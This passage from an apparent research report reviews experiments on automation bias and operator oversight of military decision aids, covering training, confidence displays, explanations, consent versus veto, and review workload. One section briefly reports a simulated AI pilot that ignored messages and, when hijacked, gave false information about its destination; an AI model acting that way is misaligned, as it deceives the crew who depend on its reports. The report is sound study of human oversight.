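In Lee and See's terms, these operators' trust had high functional specificity, which usually helps because a bad alarm doesn't lead them to distrust a good diagnosis. But practice with one kind of failure then protects only against that kind, so a course meant to reduce both commission and omission errors has to include both wrong diagnoses and missed alarms. Distrust may spread more easily when a machine has a single function. In the joystick-and-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms also made people rely less on the aid when it was silent.

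*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results for instructions support this, since most people who received the general warning were still unprepared for the first missed alarm. Practice with failures greatly reduced errors of the kind practiced but did not eliminate them, so prevention is too high a standard for judging it. None of these experiments retested participants weeks later, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

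### Drone crews that learned the pilot's limits

A later experiment in the drone simulator tested training for whole crews. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, describes 30 crews, each made up of two participants and a hidden experimenter who played an AI pilot. Each crew flew one routine mission and then four in which displays failed, communications broke down or the pilot misbehaved.

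Between the first mission and the last, the two humans came to trust each other more and the pilot less. Their loss of trust in the pilot was largely appropriate, because it had ignored messages and, when hijacked, had given false information about where it was going. But the analysis combined all the failures, so it cannot show whether people also blamed the pilot for blank screens that were not its fault. The routine mission always came first, so some of the growing trust between the humans may simply have come from working together for seven hours.

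The crews kept communicating with the pilot. The paper's detailed results show that navigators sent it more unprompted messages during the missions with failures, although the summary says that such messages between people and the pilot decreased. Sending more messages is sensible when a teammate is unreliable and nobody else can fill its role. Bhatti and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which moderate trust was associated with better recovery from the pilot's failures than either too little or too much trust.

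Before the missions, the researchers gave each crew one of three kinds of training. The first emphasised the AI pilot's shortcomings. In the second, which taught coordination, the pilot demonstrated the timely exchange of information so that crews would pick up the habit. The third was a control. Crews that heard about the shortcomings reported steadier trust in the pilot over time but performed no better than the control crews. Crews trained in coordination anticipated each other's needs more, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures.

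The experiment did not count commission and omission errors, but to overcome a failure of the pilot, someone has to notice that it is doing or reporting the wrong thing, which is close to avoiding a commission error. Knowing that the pilot was fallible evidently did not help crews notice such failures. They needed to know what message should have arrived by then, and from whom. With about ten crews in each group, a small benefit from the warnings could have gone undetected.

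### Prompts for misplaced trust

Training cannot correct an operator's trust at the moment it is wrong, so some researchers have built systems that monitor how people use a machine and intervene when they rely on it more or less than its reliability warrants. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada published an early test in 2020. Their 116 online participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They chose whether to rely on the drone's automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather, or to inspect the road themselves.

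The system infers overtrust when a person keeps choosing the machine although they would do better alone, and undertrust when they keep working by hand although the machine would do better. It then shows a cue to make them reconsider. In the vehicle example, the second operator would see the cue under trees, where the software is right 60 per cent of the time and the operator 75 per cent. Okamura and Yamada found that such simple cues helped people who were overtrusting the drone to adjust.

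Unlike a confidence display, which is always on the screen, such a prompt appears only when someone seems to need it. But the system needs accurate estimates of the machine's reliability in the present conditions and of the person's ability at the task. In the experiment, the researchers controlled the machine's reliability. In the field, when software misidentifies a vehicle, its estimate of its own accuracy may well be just as wrong, and the prompt would then fail to appear in the cases that matter most. Prompts can also be false alarms, and operators who receive too many will learn to dismiss them.

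An organisation could also supply the feedback that Jones and colleagues found so important by slipping cases with known answers into an operator's normal work and revealing the answers straight away. This requires no estimate of the machine's reliability in each case, and it lets operators see errors they would otherwise never discover. But the planted cases would have to resemble the real ones closely. If most of them showed vehicles on open ground, operators would learn to trust the software there and then also trust it when vehicles were under trees.

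## Which interface features reduce overreliance

Practice and feedback change what an operator knows about a machine in general, whereas an interface can help the operator judge a specific case. It can display the machine's confidence or its reasons, or make the operator think before the advice appears. A useful feature makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject much correct advice.

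### Confidence displays and graded alarms

A confidence display puts a number next to each answer, such as "hostile, 63 per cent". If the numbers are accurate, the operator can follow the machine when the number is high and look harder when it is low.

An experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suggests how much showing an AI's confidence can help. About 100 people in each condition judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People without the AI averaged 82 per cent and the AI alone scored 84 per cent, while people who saw the AI's answers and confidence averaged 89 per cent. A person could reach 89 per cent by copying the AI on the 25 reviews where it was most confident and judging the rest alone with 82 per cent accuracy, because seven of the AI's eight errors were among the rest. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence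 also did better than either people or the AI alone on book reviews and on questions from the US law school admission test.

The confidence figures may not explain this result, because every group that had the AI saw them and no group saw the AI's answers without them. Participants also learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could work out how reliable an answer with 63 per cent confidence was, which operators in the field can seldom do.

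In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) added a confidence figure to an explanation only when their simulated AI was unsure. People who saw the figure did not differ significantly from people who saw the explanation alone in how often they followed wrong suggestions or in overall accuracy.

A graded alarm applies the same idea to warnings, with a weak signal for doubtful cases and a strong one for clear cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, the aid flagged 19 hostile aircraft and 49 friendly ones, all with the same alarm. Suppose it gave a strong alarm only above a stricter threshold, which 1 per cent of friendly aircraft would pass. The signal detection model then predicts about 26 strong alarms, 17 of them for hostile aircraft, and about 42 weak alarms, 2 of them for hostile aircraft. An operator could treat most weak alarms sceptically and still take the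 strong ones seriously. This is only a calculation, and an operator who learned to ignore weak alarms altogether would let two more hostile aircraft through.

All of this depends on the machine's stated confidence being accurate. Suppose an operator is right 80 per cent of the time alone and follows the software whenever its stated confidence is above 80 per cent. If the software's figures are all 10 points too high, the operator will also follow advice that is only 70 to 80 per cent reliable, and will lose up to 10 points of accuracy on those cases. The inflated figures don't change the operator's choice in cases where the software is far better or far worse than the operator.

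Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues tested the effect of inflated AI confidence in a preliminary experiment for British defence researchers (*Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*). Twenty people each worked with an AI partner in a game about sending limited supplies to cities during a pandemic. Two versions of the AI made identical choices, but one reported confidence 10 points higher. People working with that version gradually became more confident too, but their decisions got no better or worse.

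Two features of the experiment make this result less reassuring. The game automatically adopted the choice of whichever partner was more confident, so players never had to accept or reject the AI's advice. The AI's confidence ratings, though inflated, were also still highest for its best choices. A second experiment used an AI that imitated human players, whose confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. Teams with this AI did worse than the AI did alone, yet players trusted it more than the AI with informative confidence (a median of 75 per cent against 65). A machine that is consistently overconfident is probably less dangerous than one whose confidence has little to do with whether it is right.

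### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are supposed to let people notice when a machine's reasoning is flawed. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the law school questions, they wrote a short argument for the answer, based on a commercial study guide.

Adding these explanations to the confidence display did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. People tended to be more accurate with an explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, an explanation of its answer made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions, but about 5 per cent more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were easier to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

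Better explanations did not solve the problem. Accuracy stayed about the same when a person instead of an algorithm chose the highlights. Another version highlighted the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but they did not become significantly more accurate overall. People who doubt the AI must still work out the right answer, and highlighted words may not help them much.

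Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw human highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. An organisation that chose between the two displays by asking its operators would pick the highlights, even though they had no measurable benefit.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published up to April 2025 and similarly found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions. In one study, radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced an AI's reading of a mammogram. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In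 other studies, complicated explanations added to people's mental load, very simple ones left them more open to bad advice, and offering a choice of several formats did not help them detect errors.

The review excluded conference papers, including the one by Bansal and colleagues. This is a serious gap because researchers in this field publish much of their work at conferences. However, Bansal and colleagues' results agree with the review's, so the omission probably did not make the review too pessimistic.

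Language models may make the problem worse because they can argue fluently for almost anything. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for a wrong answer in conversation was far more persuasive than a plain hint. The extra words evidently gave students more reasons to agree and few usable signs that the answer was false.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that most earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who wants to know whether highlighted words support a verdict on a review still has to read the review, and many people will skip a check that saves them no work.

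In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. Participants who saw the route could check the answer by following the line to see whether it crossed a wall, which is far quicker than solving a large maze.

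The drawn route made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it made people less likely to accept wrong exits and more accurate overall. The paper's estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the route as with it, with an interval from about 2.5 to 16.

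Further experiments varied how much effort it took to check a suggested exit. A route written out in words ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information as the drawn one but was tedious to follow, and people who saw it accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. When the display coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent or so. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

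These results fit the earlier formula for when a check is worth making. The drawn route makes the check easier, and the bonus makes an error cost more. The results also explain why an explanation can reduce overreliance in one task but not in another.

The mazes were a favourable test, though, because the researchers designed the AI's route so that it always revealed the mistake. A real system may give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, or one that has little to do with how it reached the answer. The blue line is even harder to copy, since software that could detect where its own reasoning broke the rules would normally correct the answer instead of highlighting the error.

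Some military tasks do allow explanations of this kind. In the aircraft task at the start of this report, software could display the wingtip it had analyzed beside the reference drawing for its predicted aircraft type. An operator could compare the two in about a second and easily see a mismatch. A heatmap over the same wingtip would show only which parts of the image had influenced the software's answer. When the evidence is a pattern in months of phone records, the operator may have nothing so simple to compare. Extra detail made Israeli personnel less averse to an AI's recommendations, but that kind of detail may not expose the AI's errors.

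### Answering first, waiting and asking

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, rather than making the advice easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues call such features cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and explained it, and was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

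In three designs, people did not see the AI's suggestion immediately. In one, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled the results from these designs and compared them with results from two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

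| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it named the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's mistakes. But they hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have used the AI less when it was right. The published averages imply that people chose the right ingredient in about 67 per cent of those cases with a forcing design and 72 per cent with an ordinary display. Romeo and Conti describe the two as performing similarly on right advice, and the paper doesn't test this difference, so the five-point gap is a rough estimate. If it is correct, forcing designs gain as many right answers as they lose when the AI is wrong about one time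 in five. With a more accurate AI, they would lose more than they gained, and would be worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than ignoring a right one.

Of the three designs, the 30-second wait most clearly adds time. Participants took 15 minutes on average for the whole study, or about 35 seconds for each of its 26 questions, so the wait was almost as long as a typical decision. It had no detectable advantage over the other two designs, so there is little reason to prefer it.

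People found the forcing designs, which reduced overreliance the most, more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more mentally demanding. Trust and preference were slightly lower for these designs, but those differences could have been due to chance. The paper's summary therefore goes too far when it says that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is clearer that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

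Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. The researchers measured how much participants enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised success at spotting the right ingredient from 8 to 29 per cent among those who enjoyed effort and from 9 to 26 per cent among those who did not. Only the participants who enjoyed effort improved significantly at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

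Later studies in Romeo and Conti's review support the idea that order matters. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in medical diagnosis and found that seeing the AI's suggestion first improved doctors' overall accuracy but made them more susceptible to its errors. Doctors who judged first sometimes held on to their own mistakes. The drone-strike simulation showed that people who answer first can still defer to the AI.

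Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deferring to a machine is wrong partly because it interferes with the operator's duty to exercise judgement. They recommend tools that prompt operators to reflect on a decision or give them reasons to doubt the machine. On this view, a forcing design could be worth having even if it made no difference to accuracy. A commander might reasonably accept that argument for decisions to kill but not for choosing a road.

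### Showing operators an agent's reasons

Much of the US Army's research on explanations uses route-planning tasks, in which one person may have to supervise several vehicles while a software agent plans for all of them. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014) proposed a three-level model in which the display helps the operator understand what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The levels follow a standard account of situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

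Early tests of agent transparency were encouraging. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) reported that team performance and trust calibration improved as the agent became more transparent. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues), operators chose between an agent's preferred plan and a backup plan for a group of unmanned vehicles, at three levels of transparency. According to a later Army report, access to the agent's reasoning improved performance without adding to the operators' workload. However, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that trust stopped rising when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty. Information about uncertainty should lower trust in some cases, so this result is not necessarily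 a failure.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that more information on the screen could make decisions worse. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from headquarters. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. The messages from headquarters contained the information participants needed to identify the wrong suggestions.

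One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reason for each, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours. In the first experiment, the map marked possible dangers on the current route only. In the second, which had 60 new participants, the map marked dangers on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both. The table gives the average share of suggestions accepted in each group of 20 people.

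| | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers marked on one route: wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Dangers marked on one route: right suggestions accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Dangers marked on both routes: wrong suggestions accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Dangers marked on both routes: right suggestions accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |

In the first experiment, when the agent gave reasons for its suggestions, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions and almost as many right ones, and took no longer to decide. Adding the age of the information removed most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think that it made the situation ambiguous, and that people who were unsure what to make of it deferred to the agent. This is plausible, because people who see that a report is four hours old may not know whether that is too old. The problem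 may therefore have been this detail, presented without guidance, rather than the amount of text.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. When suggestions came without reasons, six of the 20 accepted every wrong one and only two rejected them all. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was always at least as safe as the original, so some of those six may have been following instructions and seen little risk in a needless detour.

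In the second experiment, RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference. People who could see the dangers on both routes already rejected most of the wrong suggestions, which left less for the reasons to improve, but they also rejected nearly a third of the right ones. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, was about 1.4 without reasons in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. The fuller map made people more reluctant to change route but hardly improved their discrimination, whereas reasons in the first experiment raised d′ to about 2.2. Counting only commission errors would have made the fuller map look slightly better than the reasons.

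Reasons took longer to read in the second experiment, where the messages were longer. Decisions averaged 12.5 seconds with reasons and 10.9 without, though the difference may have been due to chance. The simulation paused while people decided, so they lost nothing by reading. A real convoy would keep moving or have to stop somewhere its crew might not choose.

Participants in the first experiment made their best decisions when RoboLeader gave reasons without saying how old those reasons were, but they trusted this version least and rated it the least usable. Their trust score was 54 out of 84, compared with 62 when RoboLeader added the age and 59 when it gave no reasons. Reading the reasons may have let participants see that a third of its suggestions were bad, in which case their lower trust was better calibrated.

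### The features compared

The effects in the table come from different tasks and comparisons, so the features cannot be ranked by the size of their effects. "Wrong advice" and "right advice" refer to how often people followed each kind.

| Feature | Wrong advice | Right advice | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | No detectable change when added to an explanation | No detectable change | Not reported, probably small | Weak: the largest experiment had no group without it |
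| Graded alarm | Should fall for weak alarms | Should rise for strong alarms | Extra looks at weak alarms | Calculation only |
| Explanation that argues for the answer | Rose on two of three tasks | Tended to rise | Reading time, not reported | Fairly strong: large experiment, supported by a review |
| Explanation that is quick to check | Fell in hard mazes, no clear change in easier ones | Not reported separately; overall accuracy rose in hard mazes | Not reported | Moderate: repeated, but in one artificial task where errors were always visible |
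| Display that marks the machine's error | Fell to zero | Not reported | Not reported | Weak: 15 people, and rarely possible in practice |
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably fell slightly | 30 seconds for the wait, not reported for the others | Moderate: 199 people, with later support for answering first |
| Agent's reasons for a route | Fell from 54% to 19% in one experiment, no detectable change in another | No detectable change | None to about 2 seconds | Moderate: 20 people per group, mixed results |
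| Age of information added to the reasons | Rose from 19% to 44% in one experiment, no detectable change in another | No detectable change | No detectable change | Weak to moderate: 20 people per group |
| Dangers marked on both routes | Fell from 54% to 17% | Fell from 93% to 69% | About 3 seconds | Weak: comparison between two separate experiments |

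## How the division of work and the time allowed change deference

Besides how a machine presents its advice, an organisation chooses which parts of a task the machine does, what happens if the operator does nothing, and how many recommendations an operator receives per hour. An explanation doesn't help an operator who has no time to look at it, even if it is quick to check.

### One targeting task done four ways

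Suppose a headquarters has to find an enemy rocket launcher and choose a unit to attack it. Software can do a little or a lot of this work, and researchers usually divide this automation into four stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects drone video and radar tracks and picks out the frames with vehicles in them | Identifies the launcher, chooses a unit and decides whether to fire |
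| Interpreting it | Labels one vehicle as a launcher and lists the friendly units in range | Chooses a unit and decides whether to fire |
| Recommending an action | Names the unit that should fire | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Carrying it out | Sends the order to fire | Steps in if something looks wrong |

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, call the first two stages information automation and the last two decision automation. They cite the US missile-defence system THAAD as an example of a mixture. Its software does much of the work up to and including the choice of action, but a person decides whether to carry it out.

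In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested whether the stage of a task that a machine automates affects how people handle its mistakes. Participants used a map of a simulated battlefield to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Of the three decision aids, one ranked every pairing, one showed the best three, and one showed only the best. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

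When the advice was correct, the decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and the aid that showed a single best choice improved it most. Correct recommendations also sped up decisions. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. It fell more when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, probably because people had less reason to doubt it. Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference between information and recommendations in an air-defence task in 1990.

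The aid that ranked every pairing led people into errors even though it showed them all the options. Designers who want to avoid steering the operator therefore can't rely on showing every option if the software also ranks them. Accuracy fell even at the lowest level of decision automation that Rovira and colleagues tested, which fits poorly with the advice that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo draw from the experiment, to keep such automation at a "moderate level".

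Decision aids may still be the better choice overall. If an aid adds *g* points of accuracy when it is right, compared with an information aid, and costs *l* points when it is wrong, it comes out ahead when

r × g > (1 − r) × l

where r is its reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, the loss from a wrong recommendation would have to be more than four times the gain from a right one to cancel the benefit. At 95 per cent, it would have to be more than 19 times. This treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not if the wrong recommendations include strikes on civilians.

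Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of the system in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated those ranks with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

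The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is the usual evidence for letting machines interpret but not recommend. However, the table of individual results appears to have breakdown data for only two of those six experiments, both from the Berlin laboratory where Onnasch and Manzey worked. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because someone who takes over from a failed system knows that it has failed, while someone with a wrong recommendation has to discover that it is wrong. Rovira's experiment is better evidence about bad advice, and the meta-analysis is better evidence that people lose touch with work they no longer do.

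Leaving the final step to a person may help keep them alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 pilots did a targeting task by hand, with partial automation and with full automation. In the partly automated version, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task in this version than in the fully automated one. This result measures attention, though, and an attentive pilot may still release the weapon at the wrong target.

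### Consent and veto

Once software can carry out its own recommendations, designers have to decide what it should do when the operator doesn't respond. Under approval by consent, the software acts only after the operator agrees, while under approval by veto, it acts after a set time unless the operator objects. Much of the literature calls these "management by consent" and "management by exception".

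Consent and veto give the same result if the operator reads every recommendation in time, but they differ when the operator is busy or unsure. An unread recommendation waits or lapses under consent but goes ahead under veto, so an operator with a veto can let the machine's mistake through by doing nothing. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had only about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007).

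In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four displays. One was a table of times, another was a graphical timeline, and a third added warnings of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. The fourth was a veto design, in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could stop it.

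Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and an operator who overlooked the message could still destroy the target. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in a busy mission with 13 unexpected events, and one in a quieter mission with seven unexpected events. Each person nominally had three chances to make this error in the busy mission and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were about 19 and 4 per cent.

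Cummings and Mitchell also conclude that people using the veto version showed automation bias, because they destroyed more cancelled targets than people using either timeline that left firing to the operator. But people who used the plain table and fired every weapon themselves also destroyed more cancelled targets than those two timeline groups, and none of the differences between displays was statistically significant. With three people per display, the experiment is much better evidence about workload than about vetoes.

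In the busy mission, people who had the suggestions performed worst of all, largely because they kept asking to postpone strikes. The display marked possible busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and under pressure people treated the distant, uncertain periods as seriously as the near ones. Requesting the delays added to their work.

Few studies have compared consent and veto directly, and their results are inconsistent. In 2002, Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones performed best and understood the situation best with consent. According to Cummings and Mitchell, they found no difference in a follow-up study two years later.

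Requiring operators to approve a system's recommendations does not guarantee that they check them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap in which operators approved or rejected plans from a group of combat drones. The plans were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. With more automation, they struck more things that were not targets. Cummings's 2004 research on time-critical decision aids also found that people were likely to approve recommendations even when the system was unreliable.

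Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain also simulated the control of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which an operator can redirect in flight when an urgent target appears. The missiles navigated themselves, and the operator approved which of them should go to each new target. The 42 participants, all US Navy personnel, supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Their performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to fall seriously once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

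Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared studies of operators supervising several vehicles. Operators managed 4 or 5 vehicles when they had some help with navigation and the software needed their consent for the main decisions. They managed 8 to 12 only when the software handled navigation alone or subject to their veto. These figures do not establish safe limits, because most of the studies relied on expert observation to judge whether performance was acceptable, and a person can keep 12 vehicles on schedule while checking very little of what the software proposes.

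### How many recommendations one person can check

A rough limit on checking follows from simple arithmetic. If N recommendations arrive per hour, a proper check takes m minutes, and the operator has A minutes per hour for checking, then

share checked = A / (N × m)

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The table assumes that an operator can spend 42 minutes of each hour on checks, which is the 70 per cent limit from the missile experiment.

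| Recommendations per hour | 1 minute per check | 3 minutes per check | 10 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 40 | 100% | 35% | 11% |
| 120 | 35% | 12% | 4% |

In the middle case, the operator can check 14 of 40 recommendations an hour. This example assumes that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, and that a check catches 80 per cent of errors and never rejects a right answer. Over a ten-hour shift, the software makes 20 errors. Under veto, about 14 of them go ahead, mostly because nobody checked them. Under consent, only one or two go ahead, but about 247 right recommendations lapse unread. A commander is unlikely to accept that for long. If the operator starts approving unread recommendations to clear the backlog, consent produces the same errors as veto.

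Recommendations also tend to arrive in bursts. If 14 arrive per hour at random moments and each check takes exactly three minutes, a recommendation waits an average of three and a half minutes before the operator starts on it. At 19 per hour, the operator could still in theory check them all, but the average wait would be over 28 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates of how many drones one person can control must include these waits, because long ones could make the system fail. With a veto window of 15 or 30 seconds, nearly every recommendation that had to wait would go ahead before the operator opened it, and even an idle operator could not finish a three-minute check in time.

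The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the staff needed to check targets at the pace US officials have described, which was more than 2,000 in 96 hours, or about 21 per hour. If a proper check took 15 minutes, eight people would have to be on duty around the clock, each busy about 70 per cent of the time. Checks on targets that the reviewers rejected would add to that workload. The calculation shows the staffing that a claim of careful review would imply, but not how carefully anyone checked the real targets.

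Time pressure seems to reduce checking without always increasing agreement with the machine, as in the cognitive surrender experiments. Some remedies for deference also take up time that operators need for checking. If an operator receives 40 recommendations an hour, a design that forces a 30-second wait for each one takes up 20 minutes of that hour, unless the operator can do something useful while waiting.

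An operator who cannot check every recommendation can choose which ones to check. If half of the software's errors were among the 14 recommendations with the lowest confidence ratings, checking those 14 would catch 40 per cent of all errors, compared with 28 per cent for 14 chosen at random.

### Adding a second person

Organisations often guard against deference by requiring a second person to check. The expected benefit depends on whether the two people check independently. If students in the 1999 flight task had worked in pairs, each checking independently and able to correct the other, they would have missed 17 per cent of events instead of 41 per cent, and followed 42 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 65 per cent.

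In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person student crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong recommendations about as often as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A year later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that the bias persisted in professional airline crews in a simulator, and that neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation made a detectable difference. Crews also shared false memories of the engine fire.

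Two people may fail together because they see the same screen and hear the same wrong advice. Each may also do less because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. In 2018, Dietlind Cymek found evidence of this in a simulated control room, where participants who believed a colleague was also monitoring the automation checked it less and detected fewer of its failures. In 2023, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people inspect circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others inspected boards that a robot had already checked. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of them, and people working alone found 4.2.

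Double review can work when the reviewers are more independent. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a 2008 review, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that a second reader raised the odds of detecting a cancer by about a tenth, and that having someone settle disagreements also reduced unnecessary recalls. The gain is modest for twice the reading, but larger than the flight crews achieved. This suggests that in targeting, the second officer should judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer or the first officer's decision.

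A second check also takes time that could be spent checking another recommendation for the first time. In the earlier example, two operators could divide the 40 recommendations and check 70 per cent of them once, which would catch 56 per cent of errors. If both checked the same 35 per cent, they would catch only 34 per cent of errors, even if their checks were fully independent. Double review makes most sense for a small number of decisions where an error would be very serious.

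Making people answer for their decisions requires no extra staff, but the results depend on who took part. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. What people must justify matters, because an officer who answers mainly for speed has little reason to check more.

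In the 1998 simulator experiment, by contrast, telling airline pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling more accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The instruction may have had no effect because professionals already feel about as responsible as an instruction can make them. Feeling accountable may not be what reduced the errors, since careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

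### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The review problem grows when software can write plans faster than people can read them. The US Air Force has tested such software since April 2025 in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In each sprint, companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks building tools alongside military operators. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* presents the series as a way to prototype software for fast-moving battles.

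The table combines the published results of the second and third events. The DASH 2 figures come from Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, except for the human time, which a general gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The DASH 3 figures come from DVIDS's official account, *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

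| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching weapons to targets | Planning courses of action |
| Time for the software | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Valid plans from the software | "On par" with people; 70% for one algorithm | 97% for the best tool |
| Valid plans from people | No figure | 48% |
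| Number of people and plans assessed | No figure | No figure |

The difference in speed is clearly real, but it makes the output hard to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to review one tool's output, so in practice software would have to choose which solutions people saw.

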